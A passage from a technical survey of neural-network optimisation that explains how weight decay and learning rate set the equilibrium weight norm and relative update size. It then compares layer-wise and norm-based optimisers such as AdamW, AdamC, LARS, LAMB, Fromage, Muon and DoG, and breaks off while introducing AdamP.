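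An automatic fall in the effective learning rate can be useful, since SGD normally needs a falling learning rate to converge. Arora and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-tuning* that with batch normalisation, a suitable fixed learning rate converges essentially as fast in the long run as a hand-tuned one. However, *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites a warning from Zhang and colleagues (2019) that training without weight decay may stop progressing too early, because the effective learning rate has shrunk rather than the loss.

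That risk is greater when the task keeps changing, because the network must keep learning long after its weights have grown. Under the 1/√t law, if all tasks are equally long, the relative update at the end of the 100th task is a tenth of what it was at the end of the first. In normalised networks, a falling effective learning rate is one possible cause of loss of plasticity, which is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks. Lyle and colleagues point out that limiting the weight norm of such networks can also raise the effective learning rate.

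### The balance between growth and decay

Weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − η·λ at each step, which multiplies their squared norm by about 1 − 2ηλ. Together with the growth from the gradient step, this gives

‖W_new‖² ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)·‖W‖² + η²·‖g‖².

Decay removes more from large weights than from small ones, while the gradient step adds the same amount or less. The norm therefore moves towards the value at which the two changes cancel, the equilibrium norm:

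‖W‖² = η·‖g‖² / (2λ).

At this norm the relative update is

η·‖g‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2ηλ).

For an optimiser with a fixed step length, the size of its update u replaces ‖g‖ in the first formula, and the second stays the same. The relative update depends only on the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient, not on the gradient's size. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the relative update is 0.014, so each step turns the weights by about 0.8°. Quadrupling the learning rate only doubles this angle, because the equilibrium norm also doubles.

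Momentum reduces the angle. Adam averages many noisy gradients, which partly cancel, so each step is shorter than a step along a single gradient would be. But each gradient stays in the average for many steps and pushes the weights the same way every time. Kosson and colleagues therefore add up everything that one gradient contributes to all later steps. For AdamW this total has a squared length of η²C, where C is the number of weights in the block, and it does not depend on β₁. The equilibrium squared norm is then ηC/(2λ), and the angle per step is

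√(2ηλ · (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)).

At the default β₁ of 0.9, the correction multiplies the angle by 0.23, so the 0.8° in the example becomes 0.19°. For SGD with momentum α, the angle is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)).

The same recursion implies that, with steps of fixed length, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction 2ηλ per step. The gap falls to 37% of its starting value in 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 5,000 steps in the example. Under plain gradient descent, the norm settles about twice as fast, because a norm above equilibrium also makes the gradients smaller.

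*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) instead treats the weights as a moving average of recent updates. An update's contribution fades to 37% of its original size after 1/(ηλ) steps, here 10,000, and the initial weights fade at the same rate. After several such periods, the size of the weights therefore depends on the optimiser's settings rather than the initialisation.

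### How researchers arrived at rotational equilibrium

Van Laarhoven had already derived an equilibrium norm proportional to the fourth root of η/λ by assuming that the weights stop changing late in training. Wan and colleagues object that this assumption contradicts the result. If every step still rotates the weights by √(2ηλ), only their norm has stopped changing, and training has not converged.

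Chiley and colleagues replaced the assumption with the geometric balance between growth and decay, and gave √(2ηλ) as the effective learning rate. They concluded that weight decay on normalised layers only corrects an artefact of finite steps, since gradient flow takes infinitely small steps and would not lengthen the weights. Wan and colleagues then proved that the norm approaches its equilibrium. They assumed that G, the gradient size at norm 1, changes slowly compared with the norm, but not that the loss has stopped falling. Their predictions agreed well with the norms and angles measured in image classification and object detection, including on the large datasets ImageNet and MSCOCO.

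Kosson and colleagues extended the analysis from SGD to AdamW and other optimisers and called the steady state "rotational equilibrium". Their derivation treats training as a random walk in which noise dominates the gradients. In a random walk, a new gradient is perpendicular to the weights on average even without scale invariance, so the result can also apply approximately to the matrices of a plain transformer. They report that the derivation's predictions held well for various real networks.

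The equilibrium also equalises how fast different parts of the network turn. Suppose two neurons under plain gradient descent start with the same weight norm, but one has a G 16 times larger. At first, the neuron with the larger G turns 16 times faster. Its weights then grow until their norm is four times that of the other neuron, and the relative updates, which are proportional to G/‖W‖², become equal.

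Adam with an L2 penalty lacks this balance. Weights with large gradients decay proportionally less, so they grow larger and turn more slowly. In Kosson and colleagues' formula, the equilibrium angle is inversely proportional to the cube root of G, so a neuron with a G eight times larger turns half as fast. Kosson and colleagues regard balanced rotation as an important reason AdamW outperforms Adam with an L2 penalty.

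Gains and biases usually have no weight decay, and their steps remain proportional to η. Doubling η and halving λ therefore keeps the matrices' equilibrium angle the same but doubles the steps of the gains and biases. The product ηλ fully describes the equilibrium only for the scale-invariant blocks.

### Weight decay as a growing learning rate

For a scale-invariant block, training with weight decay is equivalent to training without it at an exponentially increasing learning rate. Li and Arora proved this in 2020 for SGD with batch normalisation, including schedules that lower the learning rate in stages. The basic case follows from a change of variables. Let V_t be the weights with all the decay so far undone:

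V_t = W_t / (1 − ηλ)^t.

V_t and W_t point in the same direction, so they give the same function. Because V_t is longer, its gradient is smaller by the factor (1 − ηλ)^t. Substituting both facts into the SGD step with decay gives

V_{t+1} = V_t − η·(1 − ηλ)^(−2t−1) · g(V_t).

This is ordinary gradient descent without decay, with a learning rate that grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ηλ per step. With ηλ = 0.0001, the learning rate becomes 7.4 times larger after 10,000 steps and about 485 million times larger after 100,000. Such a schedule would normally make training diverge, but here the weights V_t grow fast enough to keep the relative updates exactly the same as in the run with decay.

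In the same year, Li, Lyu and Arora called the product ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. Two SGD runs with the same ηλ and initial weights but different learning rates differ early in training, then approach the same equilibrium angle.

### Runs that end before the norm settles

A training run can end before the weight norm reaches equilibrium. Yang and colleagues give an example with a learning rate η of 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015, and weight decay λ of 0.1. The settling time 1/(2ηλ) is then 327,680 steps, while their longest runs had 200,000.

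Before the weight norm settles, it still reflects the initialisation, and the relative update is proportional to the learning rate η. Halving η therefore halves the relative update. At equilibrium, the relative update is proportional to √η, so halving it requires dividing η by four.

Yang and colleagues use this difference to explain an error in predicting learning rates for long runs. Practitioners often find the best learning rate for several short runs and extend the trend as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Longer runs need smaller relative updates, and so lower learning rates. Eventually the learning rate is too low for the norm to settle. Beyond that point, the best learning rate falls more slowly than the line predicts.

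They tested the explanation on a model with 707 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, using shorter runs of the same model that took 13% as much computing power as the full run. With the learning rate predicted from the nominal trend, the full run would have needed 17% more computing power to reach the best loss. With the trend in the average relative update, it would have needed 1.2% more. The advantage narrowed as the shorter runs approached full length. When they used 55% of the full run's computing power, the excess was 1.5% with the nominal trend and 0.75% with the relative update trend.

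Temporary training settings can also have a lasting effect on weight norms. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had weight decay only early in training. When the decay stopped, its weight norms were 12–16% of those in a run without any decay, and by the end of training they had recovered to only 60–66%. The growth law explains why the recovery was slow. Without decay, steps of the same length add the same amount to both runs' squared norms, so the ratio between them approaches one but the difference remains. A temporary increase in the learning rate instead left larger weights and smaller relative updates for the rest of training, and all three increases tested ended with a higher loss.

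### Loss spikes when the norm falls too far

The equilibrium calculation treats G as roughly constant, but G can collapse when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. For plain gradient descent the equilibrium norm satisfies

‖W‖² = G · √(η/(2λ)),

so if G falls to a quarter, the equilibrium norm halves. The stability condition of the previous section sets a lower limit on the norm, √(η·ρ/2), where ρ is the largest curvature at norm 1. Combining the two, the equilibrium is stable only while

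G ≥ ρ · √(ηλ/2).

Once G drops below this value, decay carries the weights towards a norm at which gradient descent overshoots.

In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers whose trainable weights were all scale-invariant, using SGD at a constant learning rate for 1,000 passes through the data. The loss fell, jumped back to a high value and fell again, in regular cycles.

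Each cycle begins with a high loss and large gradients, which increase the weight norm. As the training error approaches zero, the gradients become small and weight decay starts to dominate. The norm shrinks and the effective learning rate rises until a few large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. Gradients outside it are large, so the norm grows quickly, which lowers the effective learning rate and stops the divergence before training fails completely.

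The cycles are long because decay is slow. In one of these runs, with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, decay alone would take about 69,000 steps, or 177 passes through the data, to halve the norm. Training destabilised at about pass 200. When Lobacheva and colleagues held the norm constant from pass 150, the loss never jumped. When they held it constant from pass 180, the loss rose once, recovered and then stayed low. The data, the network and the nominal learning rate were the same in all three runs, so this is good evidence that the shrinking norm causes the cycles.

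The cycles also appeared in ordinary networks with trainable gains and last layers, with momentum and data augmentation, and with Adam. Li and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made loss spikes more frequent, and that spikes can occur even when only some of a network's weights are scale-invariant. Large language models see most of their data only once or a few times and do not reach a training loss near zero, so a collapse of G is less likely to cause spikes in their pretraining.

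### Weight decay under a falling learning rate

Most training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. In AdamW the decay per step is η·λ, so a tenfold lower learning rate makes decay ten times weaker. The growth of the squared norm is proportional to η², so it becomes 100 times weaker. Decay then exceeds growth, and the weights shrink.

Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, identified this as the reason why gradient norms rise late in long language-model runs. At equilibrium under SGD, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is √(2λ/η), which rises as η falls. Defazio's correction, AdamC, multiplies the decay coefficient by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, so that the weights shrink by

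η²·λ / η_max

per step. Growth and decay now weaken together, and the equilibrium norm stays the same throughout the schedule. The table compares the two rules after a tenfold fall in the learning rate, assuming that the norm has time to settle and that G does not change.

| Quantity after the fall | Constant λ (AdamW) | λ scaled with the learning rate (AdamC) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 32% of its earlier value | Unchanged |
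| Gradient of a scale-invariant block | 3.2 times larger | Unchanged |
| Relative update | 32% of its earlier value | 10% of its earlier value |
| Settling time | 10 times longer | 100 times longer |

When a schedule lowers the learning rate tenfold, the relative update falls only about threefold under AdamW, but tenfold under AdamC. Defazio reports that the correction removed the rise in gradient norms and lowered the loss throughout training.

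Researchers disagree about why the rule works and which layers it should cover. Defazio's theory covers only layers directly followed by normalisation, where gradients are exactly perpendicular to the weights. But Chou (2025) points out in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* that Defazio applied the rule to every matrix except the output layer of a Llama-style transformer, in which few matrices are directly followed by normalisation. Chou derives the same rule by assuming instead that, at the steady state, an update is statistically independent of the weights, however the optimiser computes it.

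To test the geometric account, Chou modified AdamW so that the perpendicular part of each step could change the weights' direction but not their norm. An image classifier trained this way on ImageNet reached 77.15% accuracy, compared with 77.45% for ordinary AdamW, and its weight norms were nearly the same. Chou takes this as evidence against the geometric account.

The result is less damaging to rotational equilibrium than it seems. Momentum gives each step an outward component. In the random-walk model with β₁ = 0.9, that component accounts for 18/19 of the growth in the squared norm, and the perpendicular part of the current step accounts for the other 1/19. Removing the perpendicular part should therefore change the norm by less than 3%. Kosson and colleagues analyse the total contribution of each gradient, which can still be perpendicular to the weights.

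Chou derives a similar correction for optimisers that normalise the update after applying momentum. Stronger momentum makes successive steps more alike, so they move the weights further. Multiplying the learning rate by √((1 + β)/(1 − β)), where β is the momentum coefficient, accounts for this. In image classifiers with β between 0.5 and 0.99, the best corrected learning rates were within a factor of two of each other, while the best uncorrected rate varied systematically with β.

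*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) applies the scaled decay to Muon. Muon ignores the gradient's size, so gradient growth cannot be the reason to scale the decay. Apte argues instead that constant decay pulls training away from the minimum of the loss. For the loss ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.1, gradient descent with constant decay ends at w = 0.909 instead of 1. With scaled decay and a learning rate that falls to zero slowly enough, it reaches 1.

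This argument holds only if the scale of the weights affects the loss. In a scale-invariant block, pulling the weights towards the origin does not change the function, so decay cannot move the block away from the best function in this way. For Muon, Apte also proves that constant decay eventually limits the singular values of the weights, but the limit is loose. With the usual scale factor of 0.2·√max(m, n) and λ = 0.1, it is 64 for a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix. The faster fall in relative updates is another possible explanation, and it applies to both Muon and AdamW.

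Apte trained mixture-of-experts models of 72 to 932 million parameters on about 600 tokens per active parameter. The largest model reached a validation loss of 2.675 in about 30% fewer steps with scaled decay (264,000) than with constant decay (374,000). Under constant decay the weight norms peaked early and then fell steadily, while under scaled decay they settled at a roughly constant value. Both runs used λ = 0.1, which gives the scaled version less decay in total, so some of the gain could come from weaker decay rather than its timing. Fixing the weight norm also makes the relative update follow the schedule, but *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (2026) found that this beat constant weight decay under one schedule and lost to it under another.

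### AdamC in the Beam model

Reflection AI used AdamC to pretrain its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam normalises its queries and keys as well as the output of each branch, so more of its matrices are scale-invariant than in a plain pre-norm transformer. The team applied the scaled decay to all weights except biases and gains, including weights that no normalisation layer follows.

The peak learning rate was 0.00076, and the peak decay removed 0.018% of each weight per step. If λ_max is this peak fraction and s is the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, the report's formulas are

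relative update = s·√(2λ_max), settling time = 1/(2·s²·λ_max).

At the peak learning rate, the relative update was 1.9% and the settling time was about 2,800 steps, in a run of roughly 470,000 steps. The norm could therefore settle soon after the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises to its peak. By the time the learning rate had fallen to a tenth of its peak, the settling time was 276,000 steps, longer than the rest of the run. This delay does little harm under AdamC because the equilibrium norm stays constant, whereas under AdamW the equilibrium norm falls and the weights would lag behind it.

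The 1.9% figure is probably too high. The report's derivation neglects the inner product between the weights and the update, which matters with momentum. With Kosson and colleagues' correction for β₁ = 0.9, the predicted relative update is 0.44%, or 0.25° per step. The correction is a constant factor, so it does not affect the shape of the schedule or how the team tuned the model.

That tuning relied on the equilibrium formulas. Multiplying the peak learning rate by α and the peak decay by α² multiplies the relative update by α and leaves the predicted norm unchanged. The team could therefore search over α alone instead of every combination of learning rate and decay. For each doubling of the training data, the team used the same scaling rule to cut the peak learning rate by 20% and the peak decay by 36%, which lowers the predicted relative update by 20% at the same weight norm.

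## Measuring the distance between networks by relative change

The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. It changes as the weights move, so a step that is too long can raise the loss. An optimiser therefore needs a measure of distance that predicts how far the weights can move before the gradient becomes unreliable. Plain gradient descent measures distance by the absolute length of the step.

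Bernstein and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. Let g_l be the gradient for layer l and θ_l the angle between the step ΔW_l and −g_l. The change in the loss is then at most

−Σ ‖g_l‖ · ‖ΔW_l‖ · (cos θ_l − r_l),

where r_l is the largest relative change in g_l anywhere along the step. A longer step increases ‖ΔW_l‖, which promises more progress, but it usually increases r_l as well. The loss is certain to fall if r_l stays below cos θ_l in every layer. Standard optimisation theory assumes that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the absolute length of the step. Bernstein and colleagues instead estimate r_l from the layered structure of the network.

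### A bound for layered networks

In the two-weight example, the bound on the output change came from multiplying one factor per weight. The main theorem extends this to a network of L layers, h_l = φ(W_l·h_{l−1}). If f is the old output for some input and f̃ is the new one, then

‖f̃ − f‖ / ‖f‖ ≤ (κ²·β/α)^L · [∏ (1 + ‖ΔW_l‖/‖W_l‖) − 1].

The proof proceeds layer by layer. Let r be the relative update of a matrix W, and R the relative change in the features that enter it, from h to h̃. The summed inputs change by

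ΔW·h̃ + W·(h̃ − h).

Suppose that every matrix stretched all vectors in proportion to its Frobenius norm. The first term would then add a relative change of at most r·(1 + R), and the second would add R. Their sum is (1 + r)·(1 + R) − 1, so each layer contributes one more factor to the product.

Real matrices stretch some directions more than others. The theorem accounts for this by assuming that the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is at most κ for every update and for every weight matrix before and after the step.

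The theorem assumes that the nonlinearity φ multiplies the length of every vector, and the distance between any two vectors, by a factor between α and β. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, meets this condition. Ordinary ReLU does not, because it can turn a nonzero vector into zero. Bernstein and colleagues model ReLU with α = β = ½, reasoning that it transmits half of its possible inputs.

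### Deep relative trust and the largest safe step

The theorem concerns outputs, but the descent condition needs a bound on gradients. Most of the factors in a layer's gradient are themselves outputs or derivatives of parts of the network, and the same kind of bound applies to them. Bernstein and colleagues therefore assume that the whole gradient satisfies

r_l ≤ ∏ (1 + ‖ΔW_k‖/‖W_k‖) − 1.

They call this assumption deep relative trust. It sets α = β and κ = 1, which removes the leading factor, and ignores how the derivative of the loss with respect to the output changes.

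If every layer changes by 1%, the assumption allows the gradient of a 16-layer network to change by 1.01¹⁶ − 1, or about 17%. If every relative update is at most η, the loss is certain to fall when

η < (1 + cos θ)^(1/L) − 1

for the angle θ in every layer. The table gives this limit for a step exactly along the negative gradient and for one at 60° to it.

| Layers | Limit at 0° | Limit at 60° |
|---|---|---|
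| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 16 | 4.4% | 2.6% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

For deep networks the limit is roughly proportional to 1/L, because small changes in many layers compound.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this on networks with 2 and 16 layers that classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They froze each network at ten points in training and moved every matrix along its full-data gradient, by up to 10% of its norm. In the 16-layer network, the loss and the relative change in the first layer's gradient grew almost exponentially with the size of the step. The growth was much milder with two layers. When every layer changes by 10%, deep relative trust allows the gradient to change by up to 21% for two layers and about 360% for 16.

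The test supports the claim that changes compound with depth. It is weaker evidence on whether relative size matters more than absolute size, because Bernstein and colleagues did not rescale the weights while keeping the function fixed.

### How loose the bound is

The theorem is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee for deep networks. Even a condition number of 2, with α = β, multiplies the bound for 16 layers by 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, which raises the bound in the example from 17% to a 740-million-fold change. The gradient from a single training example has rank one, so its smallest singular value is zero and no finite κ exists. Bernstein and colleagues reply that a little noise usually makes the updates full-rank, but the updates' condition numbers can still be enormous.

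Deep relative trust avoids these huge numbers by dropping the factor, but it is then no longer a guarantee. It can overestimate the effect of a step when changes in different layers cancel, and it can also underestimate the effect. For example, the 1,024 × 1,024 identity matrix has a Frobenius norm of 32, so a rank-one update of norm 0.32 is a relative update of 1%, but it can change the output by 32% for an input in the right direction.

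The theorem covers only plain stacks of layers, so it also leaves out networks with residual connections. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that these connections reduce a network's effective depth.

### LARS and LAMB

Optimisers that scale each layer's step to its weight norm predate this theory. In *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks*, You, Gitman and Ginsburg (2017) wanted to train image classifiers with very large batches, which can be split across many processors. A larger batch means fewer steps per pass through the data, so practitioners raise the learning rate to compensate, which can make training diverge.

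Yang You and colleagues added batch normalisation to AlexNet, an image classifier, and measured the ratio of weight norm to gradient norm in each layer after one training step. The ratio was 5.76 in the first convolutional layer and 1,345 in a fully connected layer. At these ratios, a plain SGD step with a learning rate of 0.3 would change the convolutional layer's weights by 5.2% and the fully connected layer's by only 0.02%, so no single learning rate suits both.

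Their method, layer-wise adaptive rate scaling (LARS), feeds each layer's momentum with

η · τ · ‖W‖ / (‖g‖ + λ·‖W‖) · (g + λ·W),

where λ is the weight decay coefficient and τ is a "trust coefficient", which they set to 0.001. With the learning rate of 10 that they used for several runs, each new gradient contributes at most 1% of the layer's weight norm. Momentum then adds up successive contributions. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet.

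| Network | Batch 512, SGD | Batch 8,192, SGD | Batch 8,192, LARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 58.8% | 44.8% | 58.2% |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation | 60.2% | 58.0% | 60.1% |

LARS recovered nearly all the accuracy lost in large-batch training. Batch normalisation alone recovered most of it, perhaps because large steps enlarge scale-invariant weights, which makes later relative updates smaller. With LARS, ResNet-50 reached 72.3% accuracy at a batch size of 32,000, compared with 73.0% for SGD at 256.

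LARS performed poorly on the language model BERT. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, kept the scaling but replaced the gradient with Adam's direction. If r is that direction, their optimiser LAMB takes the step

−η · φ(‖W‖) · (r + λ·W) / ‖r + λ·W‖.

Here φ clips the weight norm to a fixed range. When the norm is within that range, the relative update is exactly η. Without the lower limit, a block that starts at zero could never move. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, describes the common factor in such methods as a trust ratio, the weight norm divided by the norm of the proposed update.

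With LAMB, BERT trained at a batch size above 32,000 without losing quality, and training time fell from three days to 76 minutes. Most of the speedup came from using 1,024 chips instead of 16, while LAMB made such a large batch usable.

### Fromage and its correction for growing weights

Deep relative trust leads to almost the same rule as LARS. The largest step that it permits follows the gradient in every layer, with the same relative size:

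ΔW = −η · (‖W‖/‖g‖) · g.

In a scale-invariant block this step is perpendicular to the weights, so it multiplies their norm by √(1 + η²). Because the step gets longer as the weights grow, the norm increases exponentially, whereas steps of fixed length would make it grow as √t. With η = 0.01, the norm is multiplied by 1.6 after 10,000 steps, 148 after 100,000 and about 5 × 10²¹ after a million. The relative update stays at 1%, so learning does not slow down, but the weights eventually overflow. LARS relies on weight decay to prevent this.

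Bernstein and colleagues instead divide the result of each step by √(1 + η²):

W ← (W − η · (‖W‖/‖g‖) · g) / √(1 + η²).

They call this optimiser Fromage, short for Frobenius matched gradient descent. When a step is perpendicular to the weights, the division restores their previous norm exactly, without a decay coefficient to tune. When they removed the division while training an image generator with normalised layers, the weight norms grew until they overflowed.

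Fromage trained networks of at least 50 layers on MNIST without normalisation or residual connections, whereas SGD and Adam failed beyond about 25 layers. Deeper networks needed a smaller η, consistent with the theoretical limit. On four tasks that were more typical, η = 0.01 was always the best of the tested values, while SGD and Adam needed different learning rates for different tasks. The table shows the results, and lower numbers are better throughout. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones.

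| Task and measure | Data | SGD | Fromage | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, loss | Training | 0.00015 | 0.000025 | 0.00006 |
| CIFAR-10, loss | Test | 0.545 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet, loss | Training | 2.020 | 2.001 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet, loss | Test | 1.091 | 1.126 | 1.184 |
| Image generation, FID | Training | 34 | 16 | 23.7 |
| Image generation, FID | Test | 34 | 16 | 23.9 |
| Small transformer, perplexity | Training | 150.0 | 66.1 | 36.8 |
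| Small transformer, perplexity | Test | 169.6 | 171.1 | 172.7 |

Controlling the relative size of updates made the learning rate easier to choose, but it did not always give the best model. SGD had the lowest test loss on ImageNet, and Adam fitted the transformer's training data much better than Fromage did. Fromage at first overfitted heavily on CIFAR-10 and the transformer. Bernstein and colleagues corrected this by keeping each layer's norm at or below its initial value.

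### A distance over paths

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes the relative size of an update to a whole weight matrix. Neyshabur and colleagues designed the distance behind Path-SGD to avoid this. They multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output and collect the products in a vector. The distance between two networks is the distance between their vectors. Rescaling a neuron leaves every product unchanged, because each path through the neuron contains one weight multiplied by c and one divided by c.

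Minimising the loss exactly under this distance is hard, so Path-SGD treats each weight as if the others were fixed. It divides each weight's gradient by a sum over all paths through that weight, where each term is the squared product of the other weights on the path.

The two-weight network f = a·b·x has one path, so the gradient for a is divided by b² and the gradient for b by a². If the loss falls by one unit for each unit that a·b rises, the steps are η/b for a and η/a for b. With η = 0.1, both weights grow by 10% from either (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), as they did with the separate learning rates described earlier.

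The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but summing over them takes only about as much work as processing one extra training example. Neyshabur and colleagues used batches of 100, so this adds about 1% to the work of each step. Even when the network started out balanced, Path-SGD often reached a given loss faster than SGD, and its test error was sometimes considerably lower, although SGD did slightly better on CIFAR-100. Bernstein and colleagues object that a distance can be invariant and still not match how a network responds to large changes.

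### Frobenius or spectral norm

LARS, LAMB and Fromage all compare Frobenius norms. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) point out that the earlier argument for doing this wrongly assumes that the singular values of weights and updates are distributed in the same way. In practice, the norm of a random initial weight matrix is spread over many singular values, while the norm of a gradient is concentrated in a few.

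The gradient for one training example is the product of a column vector and the transposed layer input h. This matrix has rank one, and its single input direction is h itself. The update therefore changes the output by the full amount that its spectral norm allows:

‖ΔW·h‖ = ‖ΔW‖_spectral · ‖h‖.

Gradients can remain concentrated in a few directions even after averaging over a batch. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm) of gradients in small networks with layers 300 wide. It stayed below 10 even for large batches, out of a possible 300.

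Take a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random entries with mean zero and variance one. Its Frobenius norm is about 4,096, but its spectral norm is only about 2 × √4,096 = 128. A rank-one update of norm 64 has very different relative sizes in the two norms:

| Norm | Weights | Update | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 4,096 | 64 | 1.6% |
| Spectral | 128 | 64 | 50% |

The spectral figure is much closer to the effect on the output. The random matrix makes a typical input about 64 times longer, so for an input aligned with the update, the change in the output is as long as the original output.

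The gap between the spectral and Frobenius ratios grows with width. For a square random matrix with n rows and a rank-one update, the spectral ratio is √n/2 times the Frobenius ratio. If the width quadruples and the Frobenius ratio stays fixed, the update therefore has twice the effect on aligned inputs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the Frobenius ratio should shrink in proportion to 1/√min(n_in, n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output features.

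Their own rule, the spectral condition, keeps the typical size of features and of their changes independent of width. It requires both the weights and the updates to have spectral norms proportional to

√(n_out/n_in).

The relative spectral change then stays roughly constant as the network gets wider. When Yang and colleagues compared this scaling with an older one, the relative changes in features and in the weights' spectral norm held steady across widths under their condition but shrank as width increased under the older scaling. Whether the weights of a wide network "barely move" during training depends on the norm used, because the change can be negligible in each entry but large in spectral norm.

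### From single layers to the modular norm

A whole network also needs a rule for combining its layers. Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, take the maximum over layers,

‖ΔW‖_modular = max(s_1·‖ΔW_1‖, …, s_L·‖ΔW_L‖),

where each layer has its own norm. For an ordinary matrix this is √(n_in/n_out) times the spectral norm, which measures how much the matrix can increase the root mean square of its input.

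The constants s_l follow from the architecture. Each part of the network has a sensitivity, which bounds how much it amplifies a change in its input, and a mass, which sets its share of the learning. For two layers of equal mass and sensitivity one, both constants are 2. A step of modular norm η then changes each layer by at most η/2, and to first order the output changes by at most η. With 16 such layers, the limit for each is η/16, and in general it falls as 1/L with the number of layers L, as in deep relative trust.

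The user can wrap Adam or SGD so that each layer's update has a fixed size, measured in that layer's own norm. With this wrapping, learning rates tuned on small networks stayed close to optimal on wider and deeper ones, both in image classifiers and in small GPT models. Wrapped SGD could also train a GPT model. Estimating spectral norms adds a modest amount of computation to each step.

The modular norm measures the absolute size of an update, without dividing by the size of the weights. It works as a relative measure because Large and colleagues start each matrix at norm one. They do not hold the norm there during training, so an update of a given size becomes a smaller relative change if the matrix's norm grows. Later optimisers prevent this by fixing the norm, as Hyperball does with the Frobenius norm.

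### Muon and the choice of norm

Muon limits the spectral norm of each step, and its update PQᵀ is spread evenly over all directions, unlike a raw gradient. For the random 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a Muon step with spectral norm 1.28 has a Frobenius norm of about 82. The step's relative size is 1% in the spectral norm and 2% in the Frobenius norm, and this factor of two is the same at any width for square random matrices. With Muon, the Frobenius ratio is therefore a reasonable substitute for the spectral one, at least while the weights still resemble random matrices.

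Pethick and colleagues offer another way to read Muon's steps when it uses decoupled weight decay. The update has the form

W ← (1 − ηλ)·W + ηλ·Z,

where Z is a matrix on the surface of a ball in the spectral norm. Each step moves the weights a fraction ηλ of the way towards Z. The radius of the ball is Muon's scale factor divided by λ, which reproduces the limit of 64 in the earlier 1,024 × 1,024 example. In this reading, the decay fraction is the real step size, and it is relative to the ball, not to the current weights.

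Recent comparisons, several of which Xu reviews, favour optimisers that treat weights as matrices, but not only those based on the spectral norm. In Liu and colleagues' scaling study, Muon matched AdamW with about 52% of the training computation. Wen and colleagues compared ten optimisers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best matrix-based methods were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on small models, but only about 1.1 times as efficient on the largest.

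One rival is SOAP, which runs an Adam-style update in a rotated coordinate system derived from past gradients. Khona and colleagues tested models with several billion parameters and found that SOAP and Muon both beat AdamW, with a version of SOAP slightly ahead. Frans and colleagues found that Muon equalised singular values more closely than SOAP but made less progress per step. They attribute much of SOAP's advantage to its adjustment for the variance of past gradients, which a norm on the current step cannot capture.

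The best norm may also differ between layers. Scion, a relative of Muon, assigns separate norms to the input layer, the hidden layers and the output head. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Scion to train language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on up to 138 billion tokens. They measured the size of the output head's weights by the largest logit the head could produce from a normalised input. For the best combination of learning rate and batch size, this norm was about 128 at every dataset size and about 170 across model sizes.

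The best loss required reaching that norm, but many worse combinations reached it too. This is consistent with scale invariance because the models had no learnable gain before the output head, so the head's absolute norm set the softmax temperature.

### Distance from the starting point

Some optimisers use "distance" in a different sense, to mean how far the weights have moved from their initial values. *DoG is SGD's Best Friend* (Ivgi, Hinder and Carmon, 2023) introduces DoG, short for "distance over gradients", a version of SGD with no learning rate to tune. Its step size is the largest such distance so far, divided by the square root of the sum of all squared gradient norms.

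The distance DoG uses is absolute. If two blocks with norms 1 and 100 have moved equally far and received the same gradients, they get the same step, even though it is 100 times larger relative to the smaller block. DoG uses the distance to estimate how far training still has to go, not how far the weights can move before the gradient becomes unreliable.

The formula still gives the right step size when the starting weights are rescaled. If a scale-invariant network starts with weights c times larger, its distances become c times larger and its gradients c times smaller, so the step size becomes c² times larger. This keeps the relative updates the same, provided that the small distance used for the first step is also multiplied by c. Applying the formula to each layer separately extends this to cases where one layer's weights are scaled up and another's are scaled down to compensate. When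 Ivgi and colleagues adapted pretrained vision and language models, DoG performed nearly as well as SGD with a tuned learning rate. The per-layer version generally beat tuned SGD and came close to tuned Adam.

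## Optimisers that fix the norm and set the relative step

LARS, LAMB and Fromage make each step proportional to the current weight norm. If only the direction of a block affects the output, the optimiser can more simply hold the norm at a constant R and take steps of length η·R, so the relative update is η at every step.

Fixing the norm removes the weight decay coefficient and the delay before the norm settles, so the learning rate sets how far the weights turn at every step, starting with the first.

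### AdamP, EDM2 and nGPT

Heo and colleagues' AdamP (2020) slows the growth of the norm without fixing it. To counter the outward push of momentum, it subtracts from each Adam update u the part that lies along the weights:

u − (⟨W, u⟩ / ‖W‖²) · W.

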